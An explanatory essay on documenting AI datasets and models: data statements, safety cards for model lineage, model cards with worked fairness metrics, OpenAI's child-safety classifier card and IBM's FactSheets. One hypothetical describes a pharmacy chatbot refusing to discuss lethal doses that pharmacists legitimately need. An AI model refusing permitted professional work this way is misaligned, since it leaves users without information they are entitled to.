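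*DaN+* (2021), a collection of Danish news and social media text, has a completed data statement. The annotators were three students and one faculty member, aged 25 to 40, all White Europeans. The speakers' age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status are unknown, which is unsurprising for text from Twitter and Reddit. The provenance appendix gives the news text's source, licence and a link, but not a full data statement for the older dataset. Readers who want to know more depend on whatever documentation the source provides.

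The format has changed since 2018. The UW Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) is the third version. The second drew on comments from researchers in the field.

### From datasets to models

These formats all describe data, whereas documentation for a model covers data in only one of several sections. Under the original model card template, developers should ideally describe the training data as fully as the test data, but if the training data are confidential, they can give just basic facts, such as how many examples come from each group. One of the example cards published with the template, for a program that detects toxic comments, lists the training data as proprietary and adds only that they include comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labeled by crowd workers.

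Modern models raise a further difficulty because few developers start from nothing. Most take an existing model and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The equation for a trained model then needs two lines:

parent = A₁(D₁, h₁, s₁)

child = A₂(parent, D₂, h₂, s₂)

A perfect datasheet for D₂ contains nothing about D₁. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance in any case.

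A model's lineage can span several generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contained 147 models in five generations. Of IBM's model's 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and the other 13 were quantized, meaning they stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

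Laufer and colleagues also found that model cards tend to get shorter from one generation to the next, even though later models have more history to document, and that more of the cards consist of templates or automatically generated text.

Their trees show only the relationships that developers declare, and only those in which a model reuses or adapts another model's numbers. A model can also influence another without passing on any numbers:

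- Synthetic data: one model writes examples on which another trains.
- Distillation: a model learns to reproduce the answers of another, usually stronger one.
- AI feedback: one model scores another's answers, and training favours the answers with high scores.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe a "hidden heritage problem" in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download even though the training data and code usually stay private. People who build on such a model often can't tell whether the way it refuses requests, for example, came from its developers or from another company's model. They consider standardised disclosure of these influences rare, but they didn't measure it in their survey of 500 popular models, which counted safety keywords, usage policies and licences.

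### The safety card template

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that gives a model's origins priority over its test scores. Safety benchmarks are optional, while the sections on ancestry and alignment training are "strongly recommended". Alignment training is the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The main fields are:

| Part of the template | What the developer fills in |
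|---|---|
| Base model | Name and exact version; any further pretraining and its size; any merging with other models; changes to the architecture |
| Influence from other models | Each model's name, provider and whether it is open or closed; how it was used; whether it affected skills, style, refusals or safety rules; its share of the training and alignment data, if available |
| Synthetic data | Which models wrote it; whether the developer removed duplicates and filtered the content; what remains unknown |
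| Alignment training | Which stages the developer used, such as training on example answers or on human or AI ratings, and who or what gave the feedback |
| AI feedback | The model that gave it; how capable that model was compared with the new one; how much of the feedback people checked |
| Adversarial testing | Who tried to make the model misbehave, and when |
| Notice for later developers | A warning that the safety findings apply only to this release, with advice to repeat the tests and extend the ancestry section after any change |

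Developers of a new version may refer to the parent model's card but may not copy it word for word, which guards against the errors that spread through Google's data cards.

Much of the template consists of tick boxes, the kind of answer that Gebru and colleagues tried to discourage. Tick boxes are quick to fill in and easy for software to compare, but some provide little information. A developer can tick "yes" when asked whether the training data's sources are documented, without naming any. Free-text fields for what the developer doesn't know help compensate for this. For example, Chae and colleagues suggest stating that the model was trained on another company's synthetic data and may have picked up that company's norms.

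### A model with a missing history

Suppose a small company releases a chatbot for pharmacists, made by fine-tuning an open-weight parent model on 20,000 answers by practising pharmacists. The model card, which is accurate throughout, names the parent, links to a thorough datasheet for those answers and states that people wrote all the fine-tuning data.

The card omits how the parent model's developers trained its behaviour. They used 80,000 sample conversations written by a closed commercial model, the teacher, which also scored the parent's answers. Nobody checked the scores. Over both rounds of training, the teacher wrote 80,000 of the 100,000 examples, or 80%. Later training may have more effect, so the teacher isn't necessarily responsible for 80% of the chatbot's behaviour, but a reader of the card would have assumed that it contributed nothing.

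If a hospital's chatbot refuses to discuss lethal doses, which pharmacists need to know about, the hospital can't tell whether the refusal comes from the company, the parent model or the teacher model, or who could fix it. If the hospital buys a second chatbot to check the first, both may have learned from the same teacher and make the same mistakes. And if the company has copied the parent's safety results into its own card, those results may no longer hold, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

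| Field | The company's card | A completed safety card |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The parent's name | The parent's name and exact version |
| Other models | Nothing | The teacher: closed, used for synthetic data and AI feedback, likely to have affected style and refusals |
| Source of the examples | People wrote all the fine-tuning data | People wrote 20% of the examples over both rounds; the teacher wrote 80% |
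| Human checks on AI feedback | Nothing | None |
| Safety results | Copied from the parent | New tests on the chatbot, compared with the parent |

The company can complete the right-hand column only if the parent's developers disclosed their use of the teacher. If they didn't, the company can tick "unknown" if the template allows it. The hospital would then know that part of the history is missing, and could ask the parent's developers about it or choose another model.

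### Trade secrets

Developers have reasons to keep some of this information private. Good training data are expensive, and a contract may forbid a developer to describe someone else's data. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose a company to legal risk, including the accidental release of proprietary information. Holland and colleagues warn that even the summary statistics in some modules of their label could, in theory, let an adversary approximate the dataset's contents. A list of teacher models, with the share of data from each, would also help competitors work out how to build a similar model.

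Chae and colleagues consider the broader objection that compulsory disclosure often fails to inform people, costs a lot and may harm competition. They reply that the evidence for this comes mostly from notices to consumers, whereas the readers of a safety card are developers with technical knowledge. They add that governments may impose stricter rules if companies disclose too little voluntarily; EU law already requires public summaries of training data for general-purpose models. These replies address the cost and usefulness of disclosure more than concerns about secrecy.

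A better answer to the secrecy argument is that developers can disclose some details and withhold others. A developer can name a teacher model without publishing any text it generated, and Chae and colleagues recommend disclosing ancestry even when the earlier models are proprietary. Holland and colleagues suggest that some modules of the nutrition label could stand in for a dataset that its owner can't release. Developers can mark the details they keep secret as withheld, so that readers don't assume they are unknown.

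This answer works less well when the developer wants to keep the teacher model's name secret. For example, a developer that trained on another company's outputs against that company's terms would have a strong reason to leave the field blank or tick "no".

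## Describing the evaluation: the model card

Datasheets and ancestry records describe what went into a model. A buyer also needs to know how often the finished model is wrong, and for whom. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to report this in one or two pages. The systematic errors they knew of in commercial models had come to light only after release, when the people affected complained. They wanted buyers to be able to compare models before using them, and hoped people harmed by a model's mistakes could use its card to seek a remedy.

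### The nine sections

| Section | Main contents | What a reader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address | Whether this is the current version, and whether a known fault applies to it |
| Intended use | Planned tasks and users; uses that are out of scope | Whether to consider the model for the job at all |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Whether the developers thought about the reader's conditions |
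| Metrics | Error measures, decision thresholds, method of estimating uncertainty | Whether the scores count the mistakes that matter to the reader |
| Evaluation data | Test sets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | Whether the test resembles the reader's own use |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise basic figures for each group | Which groups the model may have seen too rarely |
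| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations, with confidence intervals | Whether the model works well enough for the people concerned |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, precautions | Whether the use needs more safeguards |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests, advice | What to test before relying on the model |

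The developer's name on a model card may point to a conflict of interest, and the date indicates which techniques and data were available at the time.

The section on intended use was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. A good entry is specific, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). If possible, it also names a model better suited to the excluded task.

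Mitchell and colleagues ask for test sets that other people can obtain and use to repeat the evaluation. They also advise developers to include difficult cases. For a model that will be used in an office where the staff are similar, they suggest one test set that matches the staff and another with children, elderly people and others from outside the office. The harder set may expose faults that routine testing would miss.

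The ethical questions on a model card include whether the model could inform decisions about health or safety, whom it might harm, and how severe and likely the harm would be. Developers who can't estimate a risk should write that they considered it and that it remains unknown.

Developers may add or adapt sections of a model card, so the format suits both a plant identifier and a face detector. However, the cards of two similar models may contain different measurements.

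### Relevant and evaluated factors

A model's performance can vary with the people being recorded, the recording equipment and the surroundings. A face detector, for example, may do worse with a particular lens, in poor light or in humid air.

The template has separate prompts for relevant factors and evaluation factors. Relevant factors are those that could foreseeably change the results, and developers should explain how they identified them. Evaluation factors are those for which the card contains results. If the two lists differ, developers should give the reason. For instance, skin type is relevant to face detection, but a developer may have no test pictures labelled by skin type.

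The difference between the lists shows which factors the developers haven't tested. Suppose the developers of a door camera list age, gender and lighting as relevant but report results only for age and gender. A customer with a dark entrance then knows to try the camera there before buying it. Without the longer list, the customer might have mistaken the age and gender results for a full evaluation. The prompt doesn't help with factors the developers never thought of, since those will be missing from both lists.

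### Single groups and intersections

Unitary results cover one characteristic at a time, such as all women or all older people. Intersectional results cover combinations, such as older women. A model can look perfectly even on unitary results and still treat some people much worse than others. In this invented example, each combination of age and gender has 100 people, and the figures are the shares that a model gets wrong:

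| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Older | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| All ages | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A card with only the unitary results would contain four identical figures of 10%. Older men could not learn from it that the model fails them nine times as often as older women.

The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Mitchell and colleagues retell one of her examples, a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The company hired many women as secretaries, all of them White, and many Black people for its factories, all of them men. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women.

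### Four error rates

A smile detector can be right or wrong in two ways each. A true positive is a smile that it finds, and a true negative is a straight face that it recognises as one. A false positive is a straight face that it labels as a smile, and a false negative is a smile that it misses. Four error rates follow from the counts (TP, TN, FP and FN):

| Rate | Formula | Meaning for a smile detector |
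|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unsmiling people whom it labels as smiling |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of smiling people whom it misses |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | Share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong |

The false positive and false negative rates are the shares of actual negatives and actual positives that the model mislabels. Users usually see only the model's label, and the false discovery and false omission rates are the shares of positive and negative labels that are wrong.

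People can disagree about which rate matters most. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the operators of a surveillance system may want few false negatives so they don't miss anyone, while the people under surveillance may care more about false positives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend publishing all four rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.

Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 people in group A, half of whom are smiling, and 100 people in group B, 20 of whom are smiling.

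| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| Not smiling | 500 | 80 | 580 |
| Missed smiles (FN) | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| False smiles (FP) | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| False negative rate | 4.0% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| False discovery rate | 4.0% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| False omission rate | 4.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

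The model labelled 30 people in group B as smiling and was wrong about 12 of them, a false discovery rate of 40%. This doesn't show in the pooled accuracy of 95.1% or the pooled false discovery rate of 6.0%, because group A has ten times as many people.

Part of the 40% comes from the small number of smiles in group B. If the model had the same false positive and false negative rates in group B as in group A, 4% each, it would find about 19.2 of the 20 smiles and report 3.2 false ones. The false discovery rate would then be 3.2/22.4, or about 14%, still more than three times the rate in group A.

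Definitions of fairness conflict for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues mention two common ones. "Equality of opportunity" requires equal false negative rates across groups, and "equality of odds" requires equal false positive rates as well. A model with false negative and false positive rates of 4% in both groups would satisfy both definitions, but its "smiling" labels would be wrong far more often in group B. A developer who writes only that a model is fair hasn't specified which rates are equal.

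The 40% is also uncertain because only 30 positive predictions lie behind it. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a share *p* out of *n* cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/30)

which runs from 22 to 58%. For group A, with 500 positive predictions, it runs from about 2 to 6%. The test is therefore good evidence that "smiling" labels are less reliable in group B, but poor evidence of how much less.

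The false negative rate for group B is even less certain. Two missed smiles out of 20 give a rate of 10%, but the formula above is unreliable for such small counts and gives a lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval, a better approximation, runs from about 3 to 30%. That range includes group A's 4%, so this test can't show whether the model misses smiles more often in group B.

### The smile detector

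Mitchell and colleagues completed two example cards. One is for a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018 from a face recognition network. The intended uses include putting cartoon smiles on photographs, describing pictures to blind people and finding smiling photographs in a collection. Detecting emotions is out of scope, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged only what a face looked like.

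The developers list eight relevant factors: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. They evaluate only gender and age, because only those were labeled in CelebA, the public collection of celebrity photographs they used. They report all four error rates for each group, with 95% confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling, which measures how much the rates vary across many random samples drawn from the test results.

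In the breakdown, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men whom the model labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training with pictures of older men. They advise against using the model on diverse audiences and consider it most useful where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there is none, as in an app that collects "fun moments". The results only partly support that use, because an album made with the app would contain too few of the men's smiles and would include some older men who were not smiling.

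The card shows other weaknesses in the test. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so the error rates may not hold for family snapshots. The developers intended the model particularly for younger audiences but tested it on celebrities, with only "young" and "old" as age labels. The card also mixes up the definitions of the false discovery and false omission rates. It describes the false discovery rate as a fraction of negative predictions, but the correct denominator is the number of positive predictions.

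All the results are for a decision threshold of 0.5. The model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 and labels it "smiling" if the score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false "smiling" labels but increases missed smiles. Suppose a higher threshold removes eight of the 12 false "smiling" labels in group B and adds four missed smiles. The false discovery rate falls from 40% to 22% (4 of 18 "smiling" labels), the false negative rate rises from 10% to 30%, and accuracy in the group rises from 86% to 90%, although the model itself has not changed.

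A threshold of 0.5 is a common default in other work too. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026), a guide to inexpensive classifiers that check the output of AI systems, observes that people often keep this default without testing whether it suits their task. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to explain their choice of threshold. For digital cards, they proposed a slider that would show readers the error rates at other thresholds.

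### Two versions of a toxicity classifier

The other example is a card for a classifier in Perspective API, an online service that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw developed it to help human moderators and to give feedback to people writing comments. Fully automatic moderation and judgements about individuals are out of scope.

The card breaks down the results by the identity words in a comment, such as "gay" or "lesbian", rather than by who wrote it. Real comments are a poor test because some groups receive a disproportionate share of abuse. The testers instead wrote template sentences, some toxic and some harmless, and inserted different identity words into each. If the score changes when only the identity word does, the word must be responsible. According to the card, these sentences cover a small set of very specific comments.

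The metric is pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pinned AUC measures this for one group's comments mixed with a background of comments about other groups. These invented scores show why the background matters:

| Comment mentions | Harmless comment | Toxic comment |
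|---|---|---|
| "Gay" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Other identity words | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Within each row the toxic comment scores higher, so the AUC for each group alone is 1. When the rows are combined, the AUC is 0.75, because the toxic comment scores higher in only three of the four pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment. In the fourth pair, the harmless comment with "gay" scores higher than the toxic comment about someone else. A moderator who removed everything above 0.55 would delete that harmless comment and leave the toxic one online.

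The card compares version 1 of the real classifier with version 5. Version 1 did badly on several identity words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Jigsaw's team then worked on reducing the bias, and version 5 had much more even results. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that every release of a model needs a new card, since a reader with the old card would have been badly misinformed about version 5.

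They also suggest that a card at launch might have helped the team find the problem earlier. That is plausible, but this card doesn't test it. Users had already reported the fault before anyone wrote the card, so the testers knew which words to try.

### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a free image classifier for vetted organisations. The classifier estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms usually find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of those images, but new images have no fingerprint, so detecting them requires a classifier. OpenAI (2026) released a model card with the classifier, the first for any classifier of this kind according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*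 (2026) by ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software.

Seven months earlier, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, had called for such cards. Fewer than five commercial classifiers existed for new abuse images, and buyers usually couldn't find out how often any of them failed. In the experience of François and colleagues, safety teams then set thresholds badly, put human reviewers in the wrong places or gave up on the tools. OpenAI's card meets several of their requests:

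| Request in April | OpenAI's card in November |
|---|---|
| Results for photographs and for AI-generated images | Results for both |
| Results by age and gender | Results by estimated age and sex |
| Results by skin tone | Results by race |
| Comparison of video with still images | Video not yet tested |

The card also covers the trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. Recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

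In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive. This is the same improvement, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.9. Reviewers would have about half as many images to look at, but they can't tell from the comparison alone what share of the flags will be right, since precision also doubles when it goes from 5% to 10%.

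Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own, also in Newsroom America:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

These figures can't be ranked. The 72% is precision for only the flags the classifier was most confident about. The 90% is recall for one type of image. The share of bans depends on a company's rules as well as the classifier.

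The most important figures are those by race. Among abusive images tagged as showing Black children, the main detection signal flagged about 61.3%, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups on the card. Its false negative rate was thus 38.7% for images of Black children and 9.7 to 15.5% for the others, making a miss between two and a half and four times as likely. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set resembles reality. ROOST adds that results were also weaker for the youngest children.

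Rodriguez and colleagues value the card because a safety team can use these numbers to see where the classifier misses most. The team can then lower the threshold, send more images to human reviewers or add another tool. OpenAI and research funders can also use the numbers to see what to improve.

These commentators had reason to welcome a model card. Margaret Mitchell, who contributed to both articles, led the original model card proposal. Camille François, who also contributed to both, is the founding president of ROOST, which connected its review software to the classifier for the launch. They still drew attention to the card's least flattering result.

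Nobody has yet explained why the classifier misses so many images of Black children, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to investigate and show improvement. They also object to the categories, because racial groups as defined in the United States do not measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to. Because other developers publish no such cards, a buyer can't tell whether a rival product would do better or worse. A company that publishes first draws criticism for its weak results while competitors that publish nothing draw none, which François and colleagues call a "tragedy of first movers".

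### From test images to real traffic

ROOST also notes that precision on a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic, a limit the card itself explains. The cause is the same as in group B, where smiles were rare, but the effect is much larger. An invented classifier, for example, finds 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
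| Abusive images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless images | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| False flags | 10 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |

The model's false positive and false negative rates are the same in both columns. On the test set, almost every flagged image is abusive, but in real traffic only about one in 112 would be. A safety team that planned its staffing from the test-set precision would have too few reviewers. To predict its workload, the team needs both error rates and an estimate of how common abusive images are on its platform, and the prediction will be reliable only if the platform's images resemble the test images.

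Outsiders can't easily repeat a test like OpenAI's, because possessing the images is a crime in most places. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of such images. François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers. A trusted organisation would keep a set of verified images, developers would submit their classifiers, and the server would return results by type of content and by group without showing anyone the images. Buyers could also compare products on the same test. OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started its own research into the accuracy of detection tools.

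Some people object that published weaknesses could help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should combine several safeguards so that exploiting one weakness is not enough to escape detection. This reply depends on platforms having other safeguards. It is more convincing for error rates by group, which a safety team needs in order to add those safeguards, than for details of how the classifier reaches its decisions.

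### Missing and mistaken labels

Developers can report results by group only if someone has assigned people to groups. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as other people's perceptions. If neither is available, developers can use pictures of public figures whose identities are widely known. Because group labels are sensitive, Mitchell and colleagues also advise developers to ask privacy and legal experts which characteristics they may infer and how to store them.

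Annotators assigned the smile detector's gender and age labels by appearance, choosing between two options for each. People who fit neither gender option could not appear as a separate group, which the developers list as a caveat.

Labelling mistakes can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of images from one group and 10% from another of the same size, and annotators put one in five images, chosen at random, in the wrong group. Each labelled group then contains some of the other's images, so the measured miss rates are 34% and 16%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. If the labels on OpenAI's test images contain random errors, the true gap between racial groups may be wider than the published one. Errors that are not random could make the published gap either too wide or too narrow.

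### Small groups

Rare groups often need the most attention but have the least data. To estimate group B's false discovery rate of 40% to within five percentage points, the developer would need about 370 positive predictions instead of 30. At the same rate of positive predictions, this would require testing more than 1,200 people from the group instead of 100.

Combining factors makes the shortage of test data worse. Two genders, two age groups, six skin types and two kinds of lighting produce 48 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 pictures would have about 21 for each even if they were spread evenly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider confidence intervals especially important for combinations of factors. Developers can merge small groups to narrow the intervals, but this may hide a group for which the model performs poorly. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest artificial test data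 for people and situations that would otherwise go untested, as in the toxicity card, although a good result on artificial sentences doesn't guarantee one on real comments.

### The developer's choice of metric

A developer can mislead readers without publishing a false number. In the earlier example, the false omission rate is 4.0% in group A and 2.9% in group B. A developer who reported only that rate could truthfully write that the model makes fewer errors for the smaller group, even though 40% of the "smiling" labels it gives that group are wrong.

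The choice of metric can also be innocent. Pinned AUC was a sensible way to compare the classifier's performance across identity words without fixing a threshold, but a moderator choosing a threshold can't use it to tell how many harmless comments the classifier would flag. The smile detector's card gives all four error rates, but only at a threshold of 0.5. The two cards have no measure in common.

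The simplest remedy is for developers to publish the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) for every group they tested. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they need, combine groups and see when a figure of 40% is based on 30 predictions. They would still depend on the developer for the threshold, the labels and the choice of test data.

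## Describing a whole service: IBM's FactSheets

A model card covers one model, but customers often pay for a service that contains several. Arnold and colleagues define an AI service as a function that customers call over the internet, usually through a programming interface (API). For example, a customer of a speech translation service sends a recording in one language and gets back speech in another. The service uses one model to transcribe the recording, another to translate the text and a third to turn the translation into speech, but the customer never deals with these models separately.

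### Why the service needs its own document

Arnold and colleagues chose to document the service because that is what other developers build on. They also note that data scientists train the models, while most customers are software developers, who may need the test results explained. Their strongest argument is that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe.

A hypothetical loan-scoring service uses two models. One reads an applicant's income from a photographed payslip. The other, the credit model, uses that income and other details to predict whether the applicant will repay. The payslip reader correctly reads 98% of payslips from large employers but only 80% of those from small employers, whose layouts vary more. When it fails, it enters an income of zero, and the credit model then refuses the loan. Given correct incomes, the credit model wrongly refuses 5% of applicants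 who would repay, whether their employer is large or small.

| Reliable applicants wrongly refused | Large employers | Small employers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model alone, with correct incomes | 5% | 5% |
| Whole service | 2% + 98% × 5% = 6.9% | 20% + 80% × 5% = 24% |

The credit model's card could accurately report equal error rates for the two groups. A card for the payslip reader would include the 80%, but not the fact that applicants are refused the loan when the reader fails. A system can also be safe even if its components are unreliable. If a clerk typed in the income whenever the reader failed, the service would wrongly refuse only 5% of either group.

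Some of a service's components come from other companies. Arnold and colleagues want those companies to write FactSheets too, and the service's supplier would include these in its own. They expect market pressure to lead to this, as it does when shops pass their customers' demands on to manufacturers. That seems less likely when a small firm builds on a large company's model, because the small firm has little bargaining power.

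### A declaration by the supplier

IBM modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity. Both report the supplier's own tests, whereas certification requires an outside tester. The role of outsiders also varies in finance. Independent agencies rate corporate bonds, but a company that wants to sell shares in the United States writes its own prospectus. The Securities and Exchange Commission then examines the prospectus and expects the company to correct any problems it finds.

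Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, partly because nobody yet knew which items belonged in them. They warned that compulsory outside checks against immature requirements could hold back a young industry. They hoped competition would spread the practice, as it had with Energy Star labels for efficient appliances. Without the information in FactSheets, buyers can't tell good services from bad ones and won't pay extra for quality, which drives good suppliers out of the market. Arnold and colleagues also mention the opposing view that voluntary schemes should not stand in the way of legislation.

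A supplier's declaration normally refers to an existing standard, but AI services had no standard tests for properties such as robustness to changing data. The first FactSheets could therefore describe only the tests the supplier had chosen. Arnold and colleagues expected later ones to cite standard protocols. They argued that if the protocols were precise enough, customers could repeat the tests themselves and compulsory outside testing would be unnecessary. Customer testing is more realistic for a service than for a private dataset, since customers can send their own test cases through the API.

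### The items and a fingerprint service

The proposed items fall into five groups. Arnold and colleagues show how a supplier might answer them by completing a FactSheet for a fictitious company whose service checks fingerprints for electronic locks.

| Group | One of its questions | Answer for the fingerprint service |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "What is the intended use of the service output?" | Opening doors at call centres; employees enter a seven-digit number and scan a finger |
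| Performance | "Is there a way to verify the performance metrics"? | Yes, through the same API that customers use, though no third party has tested the service |
| Safety | "Is there any mechanism for redress if individuals are negatively affected?" | No |
| Security | "What is the plan to handle any potential security breaches?" | Shut down the service, and reconnect customers only after site visits |
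| Provenance, called "lineage" | "How were the models trained?" | "Proprietary" |

Several questions on a FactSheet have no direct counterpart on a model card. Under performance, the supplier should report how quickly the service responds and how often it is available. Under safety, the supplier should explain how it checks for drift, a decline in accuracy as real data come to differ from the training data. Under security, it should state how long it keeps customers' data and who can see them.

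The performance results show both the value and the limits of the format. A fingerprint system can let in a stranger or lock out the right person, and a stricter threshold trades the first error for the second. The supplier tested several thresholds on a public fingerprint database:

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Right person refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| At most 1 stranger in 100 | 1% | 6.0% |
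| At most 1 stranger in 1,000 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| No strangers | 0% | 12.4% |

At a call centre where 500 employees each scan a finger once a day, the 1% setting would turn away about 30 of them at the first attempt, and the strictest setting about 62. The supplier lists the 1-in-1,000 setting among its metrics but gives no result for it. The rejection rate at that setting must lie between 6.0% and 12.4%, which is a wide range for a lock manufacturer. More seriously, the service returns only "match" or "no match", and the FactSheet doesn't state which threshold the service uses.

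The answers on fairness also need careful reading. The supplier tested the service on its own employees and other office workers in its building, and saw no systematic differences by age, sex or skin tone. Elsewhere in the FactSheet, it acknowledges that the service works less well for people with a history of manual labour, whose fingers often have cuts. Testing office workers was unlikely to reveal this problem, and a lock manufacturer who read only the fairness section might sell the system to a building site without knowing about it.

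The supplier withholds how it monitors drift and when it last updated its model. It says that an employee visits customers every quarter to enrol and test a few people, but does not report the results. Arnold and colleagues accept some secrecy. They suggest that a company selling fraud detection could keep its algorithm private but name the general type and provide sample outputs with explanations. The fingerprint supplier does roughly this by citing a 1993 paper on neural networks for fingerprints.

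### How IBM's researchers produce a FactSheet

Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, describe how they documented nearly two dozen models and services, from translation to crop forecasts. People who build models, they found, have trouble imagining what others need to know about them. Their method therefore starts with the readers. A small team runs the process:

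1. Ask future readers which decisions they make and what they need to know.
2. Ask the people who build and run the model what they could record.
3. Write a template of questions.
4. Fill it in informally to find gaps.
5. Have the people who know the facts complete it for a real model.
6. Go through the result with its readers.
7. Repeat the process for other readers and purposes.

Several people supply the facts because no one knows them all. The business owner knows what the model is for and how the company will measure success. The data scientist knows how the training data were selected and changed, which algorithms were tried and how they were tuned. A validator who did not build the model tests it, and an operations engineer monitors it in use. Each records facts while doing the work, and software can collect some of them automatically.

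For the first conversations, Richards and colleagues suggest half an hour with one person in each role. The review in step 6 is more thorough. Readers imagine doing their job with the FactSheet, point out what is missing, unnecessary or confusing, and rank the information by importance.

### Fitting the form to its reader

Richards and colleagues concluded that "one size does not fit all". A FactSheet in a regulated industry may run to a hundred pages, while a start-up's may contain little more than purpose, inputs and outputs. The researchers illustrated this with an object detector from IBM's open catalogue of models. The catalogue's template has ten questions for developers choosing a model, including when it performs well, when it performs poorly and whether it can explain its decisions.

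The completed FactSheet is frank about the detector's weaknesses. IBM's testers altered 100 pictures with noise, blur and other distortions, and measured how far the output stayed the same. In one picture, the detector originally found a person and a teddy bear. After the distortion, it found a person and a dog. The testers calculated three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- number of objects: 1, because there were two both times
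- labels: 1/3, because only "person" appeared both times, out of three different labels
- areas inside the boxes: 0.94, because the boxes had hardly moved

A developer who saw only the first and last scores would not know that the output had changed from a bear to a dog. Across the test pictures, even the mildest noise and some kinds of blur cut stability to about 50%. According to the entry on domain shift (data unlike the training data), nobody tested for it.

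Richards and colleagues then imagine that a developer uses the detector in a city's repair service. Residents photograph graffiti or broken glass, and the service sends a crew to the phone's location. An ethics board that has to approve this service needs a template with less detail about the model's design and more about personal data, because a photograph could be traced to the phone's owner. The template also covers fairness, even when the training data contain no attributes such as race. For example, if crowded streets make damage harder to detect, wealthier and less crowded areas might get more repairs.

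Tailoring FactSheets makes it harder for buyers to compare two services, because the suppliers may have answered different questions. The Partnership on AI also warns that companies could use long documents to hide important facts among many minor ones. It considers a page in plain language suitable for ordinary consumers, but not enough for an audit of a high-stakes system.

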